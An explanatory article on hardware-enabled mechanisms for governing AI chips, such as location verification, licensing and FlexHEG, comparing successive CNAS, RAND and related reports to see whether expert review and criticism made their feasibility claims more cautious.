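# Review practices that keep AI governance feasibility claims honest

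## What a feasibility claim asserts and how to tell whether review changed it

Hardware governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means overseeing AI through the chips used to train and run it. Developers of the most advanced systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and the supply chain depends on a few companies, above all Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easily copied, a chip is a physical object in one place at a time. Policy research groups have therefore proposed features that would let a chip report on or restrict its own use. These features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), and they include both new circuitry and software updates that use a chip's existing security functions.

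Proposals of this kind include a feasibility claim, a statement that someone can build the mechanism to a stated level of security, by a stated time and at a stated cost. Lawmakers act on such claims. The Chip Security Act, a US bill of May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors, and it was still before Congress in early December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An amendment text on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) set a deadline of one year after enactment and called for technology that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so what the law requires would depend on a judgement about feasibility.

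Proposers and their critics have several practices for keeping feasibility claims accurate, including plain statements of readiness and public corrections. Many proposals exist in successive dated versions, which anyone can compare for evidence of whether these practices work.

### The mechanisms

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The device generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in a security module and shares the public key. It then measures something about itself, such as the firmware it has loaded, and signs the measurement with the private key. A verifier who holds the public key can confirm that the measurement came from that device.

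Ideally the measurement takes place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip contains one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that these environments have a mixed record. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a TEE for ordinary processors, by inducing faults or by inferring secrets from side channels such as power use and timing.

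Delay-based, or "ping-based", location verification relies on landmark servers at known places. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance, and several servers together can narrow down the region. An owner who slows the replies only makes the estimate less precise, which a regulator can treat as suspicious. Replies that arrive faster than the regulator's model predicts, for example over a private fibre line, are a bigger problem because they make the chip seem closer to the server than it is.

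A licensing mechanism makes a chip's operation depend on a digital licence. O'Gara and colleagues list three components: the licence, a meter that counts the work the chip does, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once it has used up its allowance. The chip checks the issuer's signature, a serial number that prevents reuse, and a device number that ties the licence to one chip. Intel already sells some chip functions this way for commercial reasons.

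Enclosures protect all of this against physical interference. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has opened it. Tamper-responsive hardware also erases its secrets or disables itself, for example when a fine sensor mesh around the chip detects a break. Engineers developed much of this technology for smart cards and other small devices, and adapting it to AI chips is difficult because they draw hundreds of watts and need heavy cooling. False alarms are also a problem, because even a low rate per chip would disrupt a cluster of thousands.

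The mechanisms depend on one another. A location check fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key to a second chip elsewhere, and a licence fails if the owner can reset the meter. Doubts about tamper protection therefore also apply to proposals that don't mention an enclosure.

### Four parts of a feasibility claim

A feasibility claim has four parts, and each needs its own evidence. The function is what the mechanism does when nobody interferes with it. Security is how well it resists a specified attacker. The date is when it will be available, and the burden is what it requires of whoever builds, runs or uses it.

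A security claim is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three settings from earlier work by Aarne and others. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and greatly fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care about being discovered. In all three, the attacker may be the chip's owner, whom conventional chip security is mainly designed to protect.

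The claim "AI chips can report their location" asserts a function, and the evidence for that function is good. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100 chips. Nvidia then built its own version, which TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes as optional software, unreleased at the time, that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said at the end of November 2026 that its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that the company would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The count is Nvidia's own, but it shows that the function is well past the design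 stage.

That number is not evidence of security, because a smuggler wants the system to report a false location, and widespread use by cooperative customers does not test that case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, accepts that software-only checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof features in the chip, and that such features would probably need significant further research. It argues that the software would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, which opposes the bill, calls geolocation technologies potentially brittle and untested at scale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) sets a lower standard than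 either side's rhetoric implies, holding that a mechanism is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even when evasion remains possible. That standard is reasonable for export enforcement against commercial smugglers but would be weak for a treaty between rival states.

The date a feasibility claim implies depends largely on what "near-term" means. Avellar uses the term for what an agency or company could implement in about one year. Ansari uses it for mechanisms that need engineering effort but no fundamental research, and sets no timeframe. Ansari rates the software version of location tracking "near-term" and a hardware version with strong tamper resistance "requires R&D". A first working product can also arrive long before wide use. Ansari cites an estimate that a meter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to be in enough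 chips.

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. Brass and Aarne judged that a software solution would probably cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years. This estimate applies only to the software version and can't be used to price the tamper-resistant one. O'Gara and colleagues still listed as open how well such protocols would scale to millions of chips, and how to limit false positives, which would disrupt legitimate users.

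In public debate, people tend to treat these parts as one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls location verification "Proven Technology". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, unproven and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review* and reports that Nvidia did not confirm it. The campaigners and the association could both be accurate if the campaigners mean the function and the association means security across every exported chip, but readers can't tell from either description whether that is what they mean.

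### Technology readiness levels

AI governance has borrowed engineers' standard vocabulary for how mature a technology is. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA formally defined in 1989 and expanded to nine in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. At TRL 1, researchers have observed and reported a basic principle. At TRL 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at TRL 9 it has worked in an actual mission. Most proposals for AI chips fall between TRL 1 and TRL 8, at levels that NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines roughly as follows.

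| TRL | State of the technology | Evidence for completing the level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Someone has identified a practical use, but no experiment or detailed analysis supports it | A written description that addresses feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the critical function | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | A rough assembly of components works in the laboratory | Test results that match predictions, and a written definition of the relevant environment |
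| 5 | A more realistic assembly works in a simulated operating environment | Test results that match predictions, and a definition of scaling requirements |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype that deals with all critical scaling issues works in a relevant environment | Test results that match predictions |
| 7 | A high-fidelity prototype works in the actual operating environment | Test results that match predictions |

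The boundary between TRL 6 and TRL 7 is less clear than the table suggests. NASA's one-line definitions of both levels use the term "operational" environment, and only the longer hardware description of TRL 6 uses "relevant" instead, so two careful raters could assign the same prototype to different levels.

For governance the more serious weakness is that the scale measures maturity in an intended environment. The conditions of spaceflight are harsh, but they do not study a satellite for flaws and change in response. An attacker does. The security functions of the H100 are in commercial use, which would put them near the top of the scale for their original job of keeping cloud customers apart. Ansari quotes a RAND report to the effect that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about components in general: TEEs, secure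 memory and counters are already in service, but their designers had other threat models in mind, and using them to enforce rules would make them a much more attractive target. (A threat model is a statement of who might attack a mechanism, with what resources and for what purpose.)

*Beyond Training* (2026), which covers governance mechanisms that operate while a model is in use, reports that fifteen mechanisms are deployable but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Ansari maps a four-point feasibility scale onto the TRLs and partly accounts for this difference by giving some mechanisms two ratings. Remote attestation, for example, is "near-term" if it builds on commercial TEEs but "requires R&D" if it must withstand a nation state with physical access. NASA's criteria would allow a fuller correction, because completing TRL 4 requires a written definition of the relevant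 environment, and a rater could include the attacker in it. If the rater doesn't, a TRL supports only the function part of a feasibility claim.

### Five practices

A readiness statement is an explicit sentence, label or rating that indicates how mature a mechanism is now. It should keep readers from mistaking a design for a product, which is easy to do because, as Ansari complains, much of the literature describes all proposals at one level of abstraction. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argued that the main limit on hardware governance is adoption rather than technical feasibility, while Ansari argued that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

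A list of unsolved problems contains the questions that researchers must answer before the mechanism can work as described. It should include any hidden dependency, meaning a single unproven component that the whole design relies on. O'Gara and colleagues attach such a list to each mechanism, and one entry under location verification asks how secure memory can keep private keys from a chip's owner. If nobody can answer that, the scheme will fail even with better timing measurements.

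Outside hardware security experts, who build or break secure chips, should catch errors that come from a lack of technical knowledge, especially the assumption that a part which is secure in one setting will be secure in another. Policy researchers are poorly placed to notice that assumption in their own drafts.

Red-teaming means trying to defeat a design, on paper or in the laboratory, to find its weaknesses. A red team has to produce an attack, while a reviewer can just ask whether a claim sounds right. Red-teaming should catch claims that people are confident in only because they know of no attack.

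A public correction is a dated, visible notice that an earlier statement was wrong or no longer holds. It comes last and deals with published claims that other people keep citing after the authors have stopped believing them. A silent edit to a web page does not qualify, because people who read the old version have no way to learn of it.

### A test for change

All five practices can take place without altering anything. A group can hold a workshop, thank the participants and publish the text it had already planned. The test therefore compares dated texts by the same proposers from before and after a review, on four points:

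- stated readiness, including the difference between "can", "could" and "would require"
- the threat model, or its absence
- scope, meaning which chips, uses and customers the claim covers
- the headline recommendation in the title, abstract or summary

The headline matters because a caveat on page 40 may never reach the person who drafts a bill.

The result is one of three grades: documented change, consistent change, or no change found. A change is documented if the authors attribute it to the review. It is consistent if it follows the review and fits its findings, but the authors do not attribute it to the review. Suppose reviewers warn a group that chip owners could extract the signing key, and the group's next paper limits its claim to cooperative customers. That change is documented if the paper credits the reviewers with the point and consistent if it does not. A general note of thanks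 shows that a review took place, but not what it changed.

Consistent changes need the most caution because causes other than review, such as document length, can produce them. Short documents sound more confident than long ones, even when the same people write both on the same day. In the executive summary by O'Gara and colleagues, the paragraph on location verification mentions no attacks, while the full section describes three classes of attack. Someone who compared an early summary with a later full report would find new caution and might credit a reviewer with it. Comparing summaries with summaries, wherever both exist, avoids this mistake.

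Technology also changes between versions. In 2024, Brass and Aarne urged chip companies to experiment with location checks, and two years later Nvidia was running a tracking tool on its customers' chips. An author who raised a readiness rating in that time may have been responding only to the product, not to review. An author might also lower a rating because someone published a new attack on a TEE that the proposal relied on.

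Internal review biases the result the opposite way because it leaves no public trace. Colleagues and invited experts often comment on a draft before publication, so the first public version may already contain the caution they asked for. Two public versions will then look alike, and the test will show no change even though review changed the claim.

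## Two early reports on governable chips, a co-author's caution and a RAND workshop

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on exporting AI chips to China. It also asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models and indicated that it could exempt chips with such features from the controls, as CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) later recounted. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a long report on the idea on 8 January 2024, and RAND published a long working paper on it ten days later. Several of their authors went on to revise, review or criticise later proposals, so texts from the next 17 months show how much of the early confidence remained.

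### CNAS's security module

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, that the chip had a current operating licence. If a check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The same hardware could let a user prove facts about a workload to an outsider, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without handing over the data. The report described export enforcement as the first use and international agreements as a later one.

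CNAS wrote that "much of the required functionality" was already in wide use, including on the most advanced AI chips. Its examples were the iPhone's blocking of unauthorised applications, Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres, and a security device that many multiplayer games use against cheats. These examples are good evidence that hardware can check software and report on itself, but the attackers differ greatly. Google owns the chips it checks and wants the check to work. A cheating player owns the hardware but has little money at stake. The iPhone is the closest parallel, because Apple has to defend it against its owner.

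The authors acknowledged this problem. They wrote that commercial versions of the technology typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that firms would have to harden them before anyone relied on them for export enforcement. They therefore proposed to proceed in stages:

- firmware updates that put an early form of operating licence on some exported chips
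- tamper-evident hardware, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally
- further hardening in later chip generations, so that inspections matter less

Outside the chip, the scheme also needed a way to track who owns each data-centre chip and some form of inspection. The authors asked the government for red-teaming and bug bounty programmes and suggested starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the AI chips of the day. They wanted the components to undergo adversarial testing before any government depended on them, which most proposals of the time did not ask for.

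The shorter announcements contain less information. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Secure, Governable Chips*, a web page from CNAS's partner on the report, lists six recommendations, including the red-teaming programme, but gives no development time and does not explain that existing chips are weak against an owner with physical access.

### What the 18-month estimate covered

CNAS thought firms could close most gaps in its architecture with moderate effort. It identified hardware security, particularly tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing, as the main technical challenge, and estimated that leading firms could achieve this with "as little as 18 months of involved technical effort (and up to 4 years)".

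The estimate is for how long the work would take after a company such as Nvidia commits its engineers. If no such chip existed by July 2025, 18 months after publication, that would not count against the estimate. This also makes the estimate hard to prove wrong, since its authors can always reply that nobody did the work.

Ansari applies the figure more widely, to on-chip meters, cryptographic proofs of training and enforcement features embedded in hardware. Ansari also attributes to CNAS the further four years for such mechanisms to spread. The executive summary of the CNAS report does not give this second figure and states only that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case".

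The two figures add up to five and a half to eight years. Ansari argues that this is about as long as a few companies will still dominate chip manufacturing, so the claim that time is running out at that rate depends on the total being right. An estimate for protecting a security module may also be a fair guide to a meter behind the same protection, but it is a poor one for proofs of training, which depend on cryptographic research as well as chip design. The first figure is well supported for hardware security but much less so for the other mechanisms, and the second is best quoted as Ansari's attribution.

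Designs with narrower aims have shorter estimated development times. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie described a minimal version of the licensing mechanism, known as offline licensing. He judged in April 2024 that existing chips could potentially support it "within a year" through a firmware update, provided they had certain relatively common security features. This does not conflict with CNAS's estimate, because Petrie was estimating the time to get a function working on existing chips, while CNAS was estimating the time to protect such functions from tampering. Quoting "a year" or "18 months" for "chip governance" without saying which of these is meant leaves out the information that makes the estimate useful.

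### RAND's working paper and its label

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* has seven authors, including Gabriel Kulp, listed first, and Lennart Heim. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces RAND's page for the paper, which describes an 81-page, web-only document about two mechanisms that could limit the use of advanced US-designed chips. CNAS later credited the paper with introducing the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" and cited it for two designs, offline licensing and "fixed set".

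Fixed set limits how many chips can work together. Training a very large model requires fast connections among thousands of chips, so a chip that can communicate at high speed with only a small group remains useful for other work but can't join a large training cluster. CNAS describes two ways to build this. Each chip could carry an updatable list of approved peers, exchange identities with any chip that tries to connect, and slow or refuse connections from chips not on the list. Or the chips could count the devices on their high-speed network and throttle themselves when the count exceeds a limit.

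According to Ansari, the RAND authors noted that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, data transfers, memory accesses and power use, and that designers could adapt these for licensing by adding logic that enforces a maximum. CNAS later cited the same counters as a reason to expect little extra overhead from metering. The counters are good evidence about burden but weak evidence about security because, as Ansari points out, firmware can reach them and Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari rates this approach the cheapest of three metering designs and the weakest against an adversary.

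Ansari also complains that policy researchers write about such mechanisms without assessing whether anyone can build them, at what cost, how soon and against which attackers. The complaint is too broad to fit these two reports. According to its abstract, the RAND report analyses threats, attack vectors and protective measures. CNAS distinguished three kinds of adversarial setting and gave a development time, and Fist had worked for a company that makes AI hardware. The reports' weakness was that their estimates rested on the authors' judgement, with no prototype to check them against.

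RAND did attach a warning about review, explaining that it uses the label "working paper" for research that shares early insights and invites informal peer review before any formal review. This matters to readers because RAND's name alone suggests a finished and checked product. CNAS called its January publication a "report", then put "A Working Paper" in the title of its December 2024 follow-up without explaining what the label meant for review. Oddly, the CNAS document with the more confident claims therefore had the more finished-sounding label.

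Citations usually drop labels of this kind. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms*, a call for grant applications, cites both January publications to support the statement that chips "can verify and enforce compliance with rules about their own use". The RAND abstract had claimed only "the potential to help achieve" US governance goals, and the CNAS report had mostly described what mechanisms "could" do once firms had hardened them. The grant call presents both as a present ability, and a bare "Kulp et al., 2024" doesn't show that the source was a working paper.

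### An engineer's objections

The most detailed outside criticism came in April 2024 from Chris Rohlf, a security engineer who recommended both documents to his readers but doubted that the mechanisms would hold. Rohlf (2024) considered the mechanisms very similar in concept to digital rights management, which stops people from copying films and games. He argued that a state with many chips to practise on could usually overcome physical protections. It could also extract the firmware and search it for flaws, or try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. He noted that trusted execution environments had repeatedly suffered from side channels, faulty cryptography and memory errors.

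Rohlf objected in particular to CNAS's use of the iPhone as an example. He granted that Apple's Secure Enclave, the phone's security module, had largely held up against attack in recent years. But defeating an export control regime is worth far more to an adversary than breaking into a phone, so an adversary would invest far more in it. A good record against weaker attackers is therefore little evidence of how the same technology would fare against stronger ones.

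His most useful contribution was to argue that designs should be judged by whether the cost of an attack grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. Let *F* be the one-time cost of finding an attack and *c* the cost of carrying it out on each chip. Defeating *N* chips then costs *F* + *cN*, or *F*/*N* + *c* per chip. If every chip runs the same flawed firmware, *c* is close to zero. Suppose finding the flaw costs $10 million. The attack then costs about $4,200 per chip for 2,400 chips, the size of one smuggling operation that CNAS describes, and $100 per chip for 100,000. If each chip instead has its own key, derived from tiny physical variations in its circuits, and the attacker needs laboratory work to extract each one, *c* stays large however many chips the attacker has.

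Rohlf went further, arguing that an implementation must be "near perfect" to provide long-term value and that there is no protection unless every sufficiently powerful processor carries the mechanism. Both claims seem too strong for export enforcement. A smuggler who must pay several thousand dollars more per chip is worse off, even if some chips still get through. The claims are more plausible against a state that wants a few very large clusters and can spend heavily on one reusable attack. On this point he and CNAS were closer than his tone implies, since CNAS had already written that existing technology was inadequate in adversarial settings. They differed on whether a few years of hardening would be enough, which neither had tested.

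Neither CNAS nor RAND appears to have replied to Rohlf in public. None of the 78 endnotes in CNAS's December paper cites him, and the paper uses the iPhone example again, calling the Secure Enclave "a highly reliable HEM". The paper does partly answer the demand for near perfection. It argues that an enclosure is still a strong deterrent if tampering is expensive or risks destroying the chip, and it notes that a licence requirement would force owners to install security patches. But it presents neither argument as a reply, and the grade on the iPhone comparison is "no change found".

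### Heim's caution and the workshop

Doubts also came from inside the RAND team. Heim argued in his own post, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, that enthusiasm for the mechanisms "should be tempered". His caution is worth more than an outsider's in one respect, because as a co-author he knew the proposal thoroughly and had helped make the case for it.

However, only Heim, one of the working paper's seven co-authors, signed the post. It did not change the paper, and someone who finds the paper through a citation has no reason to look for the post. The post is best understood as a readiness statement published separately from the claim it qualifies. It shows what Heim thought, but not whether Kulp or the other five agreed. A dated note on RAND's page for the paper, with a link to the post, would have shown the caution to the people who needed it.

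In April 2024, three months after the working paper, RAND also sought outside judgement more formally, through a workshop at which 13 experts considered four options for hardware-enabled mechanisms. The proceedings, which RAND published on 12 June 2025, reported that simpler and narrower designs may be more practical. A mechanism that does one thing has fewer parts to attack and fewer conditions to check than a general platform for many rules, so success is easier to define. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, and their opinions are not test results, but policy authors need this sort of advice before they commit to a design.

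The workshop's findings did not become public until the proceedings came out fourteen months later, and several decisions about feasibility were made in that period. In July 2024, CNAS notes, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a section on the "Feasibility of On-Chip Mechanisms for Export Control", which directed the Commerce Department to report on the subject. CNAS issued its own follow-up that December. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, about a month before the proceedings came out. Congressional staff could have asked RAND what the 13 experts had concluded, but only if they knew about the workshop.

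The delay affects some findings more than others. "Simpler designs may be more practical" was probably as true in June 2025 as in April 2024, but a judgement about a particular chip could have gone out of date when Nvidia released the next one. Checking and editing take time, and participants may need to approve what is attributed to them, but a two-page summary within a few weeks would have been enough for most purposes. By comparison, O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, took about nine months to turn an August 2024 workshop into a much longer paper.

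Late publication also makes it harder to tell whether a review had any influence. Participants may have told others what they learned, but authors who took the advice in 2024 had no published document to cite. Their texts would show at most a change consistent with the advice, even if the workshop had caused it.

RAND's own proposal gets the grade "no change found." RAND's page for the working paper gives the original publication date and mentions no revision. The workshop proceedings record a narrower view of what is practical and attribute it to the experts, but they do not amend the earlier paper.

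### CNAS's text eleven months later

CNAS offers a better comparison, because its December 2024 paper summarises the January report for the same audience. Fist wrote the January report with Aarne and Withers, and the December paper with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. Aarne and Withers are thanked in the December paper for their feedback. Both texts have executive summaries and recommendations, so passages of roughly the same kind can be compared.

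| Point of comparison | January 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What already exists | "Much of the required functionality", on various chips including advanced AI chips | "Some of the functionality", on existing AI chips |
| Security work | Existing technologies "need to be hardened" | They "must be significantly hardened" |
| Time | 18 months to four years for adequate hardware security | No estimate for hardened mechanisms; location verification is "implementable immediately" |
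| Attackers | Three settings, from minimally to openly adversarial | Well-resourced attackers, with an endnote referring to the earlier settings |
| Design | A security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips | A range of mechanisms, with no strong preference for any implementation |
| First recommendation | An executive order to get mechanisms built into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips | Public funding and partnerships for research |

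The authors now described the more ambitious mechanisms as less ready. They dropped the 18-month estimate, strengthened the language about hardening, and added a closing caveat that some mechanisms they were optimistic about "may turn out to be ineffective or counterproductive". These changes are consistent with what Heim, Rohlf and the workshop had argued. The shift from "much" to "some" is weaker evidence than it looks, because in January CNAS was describing chips of every kind, and further down the same summary it already wrote that AI chips had "some components of this architecture, but not all". In December it still held that chips from leading firms had "many of the features needed".

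CNAS now presented location verification as more ready, naming it as something policymakers could promote immediately. Review probably didn't cause this change. The December authors cite Brass and Aarne's May 2024 cost estimate, which is enough to explain the new confidence.

The threat model is less explicit in the December text, which mentions the January summary's three adversarial settings only in an endnote. The later paper is more informative about particular chips. Its appendix explains that the H100's protections fail against someone with physical access, and an endnote quotes Nvidia's statement that the chip's design does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". A technical reader would find this valuable, but it comes well after the recommendations.

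CNAS moved from recommending one architecture for every controlled chip to recommending several separate mechanisms and a programme of research. This change matches the workshop's preference for narrower designs, which could plausibly have influenced it. Kulp and Heim are among the 13 people thanked for feedback on the December paper, and the funding for the work came through RAND. But the acknowledgements don't specify what any of the 13 contributed, so the change is again consistent with the workshop's influence without being documented as a result of it.

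There are other possible explanations. The White House was about to change hands in December 2024, so it was a bad time for a plan to depend on a new executive order. The change of authors may also have mattered. But not everyone behind the January report became more modest in their aims. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general design that Aarne had spent part of that year on. The feedback also came largely from within the field. Five of the 13 reviewers (Aarne, Withers, Kulp, Heim and Aidan O'Gara) had written or would later write major papers proposing or surveying these mechanisms. Such reviewers can catch many errors but are likely to share the authors' assumptions.

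CNAS's publicity did not become more cautious as its papers did. In January, CNAS (2024) announced that its report "Creates Framework" for on-chip governance. In December, CNAS (2024) announced that new research "Proposes Solutions to Secure AI Chip Supply Chain", though the authors wrote in that paper that they did not strongly advocate particular technical implementations.

The policy suggested in the later paper also requires more security than the version it calls ready can provide. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department could presume approval for exports to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips had "secure location verification", and presume denial if they lacked it. The version that firms could implement immediately was software that relied on the H100's existing attestation functions. By the paper's own account, those protections do not hold against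 an adversary who physically possesses the chip, as a smuggler would. Such a system could still catch careless smugglers and make large operations more expensive, but a government that granted licences because of it would be relying on security that the paper lists as still needing research.

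## FlexHEG and the use of technology readiness levels

In 2024, CNAS was moving towards several narrow mechanisms, while Onni Aarne was working with James Petrie and others on a single general one. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would put a small second processor beside each AI chip and enclose both in a protective case. The second processor would check compliance with rules loaded by an agreed group of parties, who could change them later. The main intended use is an agreement between rival states, which may have no inspector or cloud company that both would trust with a full view of their AI work.

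FlexHEG's supporters described its readiness in three texts over eight months. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an unsigned memo from August, rated the components by technology readiness level (TRL) and called on funders and engineers to take up the work. A much longer interim report by Petrie and colleagues is dated 23 August 2024. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) followed in April 2025, as the second part of a series that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned. Two of the interim report's four authors, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, worked at ARIA, so the agency was part of the project rather than an outside reviewer.

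### How the guarantee works

Petrie and Aarne favour a design they call an interlock, in which the second processor, the guarantee processor, sits on the route that data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip. The guarantee processor can read what passes, block it, or encrypt it so that only approved chips can use it. When a job complies with the rules, the processor signs a certificate that the owner can show to a regulator without revealing the model or its training data.

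They work through the example of a cap on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on to clear its memory, and each interlock opens a new session with a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data, with a count for each.
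3. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
4. When results leave the cluster, the interlock signs the log, so that an outsider can add up the total.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

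Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle, because a developer could disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. An auditor could vouch for the data, or the interlock could reject any data less than a few months old. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOPs per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs in sequence to reach 10²⁷. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine waits between them, which add up to 27 months. The scheme also depends on each interlock already having an accurate FLOP count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest several sources, including power use and the chip's performance counters, but don't choose between them.

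Changes to the rules arrive as firmware. The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so no government could impose a rule alone. To stop owners from ignoring updates, the chip could also require a new licence at regular intervals, each naming the oldest firmware version still allowed. Petrie and colleagues suggested an interval of three months. They also wanted owners to be able to return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, in case the parties became too restrictive. A major drawback of this safeguard, according to the 2025 report, is that nobody could patch a security flaw in the minimal version without the owners' cooperation.

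### Readiness by colour

The memo divides the design into four layers: a secure processor, the inputs it needs to judge compliance, tamper detection with on-device enforcement, and an offline power source. Within each layer it lists mechanisms, such as a protected clock or a mesh that detects intrusion, and colours the text to show how ready each one is. Red stands for TRL 2, orange for TRL 3, yellow for TRL 4, purple for TRL 5 and blue for TRL 6. The goal was for every mechanism to reach TRL 7 or above by the end of the proposed research effort.

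Rating each part separately shows funders which parts still need research and which mainly need engineering. But the memo shows the ratings only by colour, so they are lost when someone copies the text into another document or prints it in black and white. This is a real risk because the memo invites funders to reuse its language in their own calls for proposals. Writing the level after each mechanism's name, such as "TRL 4", would have avoided the problem.

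A single level per mechanism also hides the environment in which the mechanism has worked. Meshes that detect intrusion have long protected small security processors, and IBM and a company called Private Machines sell devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. The same protection on an AI chip has to let out far more heat. Petrie and colleagues estimated the temperature difference across the wall of a sealed copper case with the formula Δ*T* = *qL*/*k*, where *q* is the heat flow per unit area, *L* the thickness of the wall and *k* the conductivity of copper. For a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres and a wall two centimetres thick, the difference is about 42°C, so the chip would run at about 62°C if the outside of the case were at 20°C. The result is encouraging, but it is only a calculation, and they wrote that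 specific designs still needed thermal analysis. A rater could therefore justify a high level for the mesh around a security processor and a low one for the same mesh around an AI chip.

The colours also don't show whether the parts work together, because they rate each part separately. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne considered this integration the main uncertainty, so the memo didn't rate the factor that mattered most to the timetable.

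The memo estimated that "a consolidated R&D effort" could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, about 16 months later. It did not specify what readiness level these prototypes would reach. Under NASA's definitions, "prototype" could mean anything from a rough laboratory assembly at TRL 4 to a high-fidelity prototype in a working data centre at TRL 7. Like CNAS's 18-month estimate, the forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because it depends on an effort that might never begin.

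The interim report of the same month is more cautious. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was technically feasible, but unsure how secure it could be, and they expected the research and development to take several years. The two texts are consistent, because a prototype can come years before a product. But a funder who read only the memo would have seen the earlier date and none of the doubt about security.

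The main text of the interim report uses short verbal notes on feasibility instead of TRLs. According to one note, for example, a self-disabling mechanism made of tiny one-way fuses can probably be manufactured, but somebody still has to design the circuits. Such notes are more useful than a colour because they survive copying and show what is missing, but they can't be matched to the memo's levels. Petrie and Aarne did not use TRLs in 2025 either, so readers can't check from the later texts whether any component had moved up a level.

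### What changed by April 2025

| Point of comparison | Memo, August 2024 | Interim report, August 2024 | Report of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Colours from TRL 2 to TRL 6 | Some variant is feasible; achievable security uncertain | "Likely feasible" for a dedicated project; integration uncertain |
| Time | Prototypes by the end of 2025 | "Several years" of research and development | Deployment in 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
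| Security required | No viable way to bypass the check | Resistance to state-level tampering, or at least a high cost per device | Tamper evidence for verification; tamper response for enforcement |
| Whether states can break the best enclosures | Not discussed | "Unclear" | "Likely" |
| Human inspections | Unnecessary | A useful addition | Part of the security |

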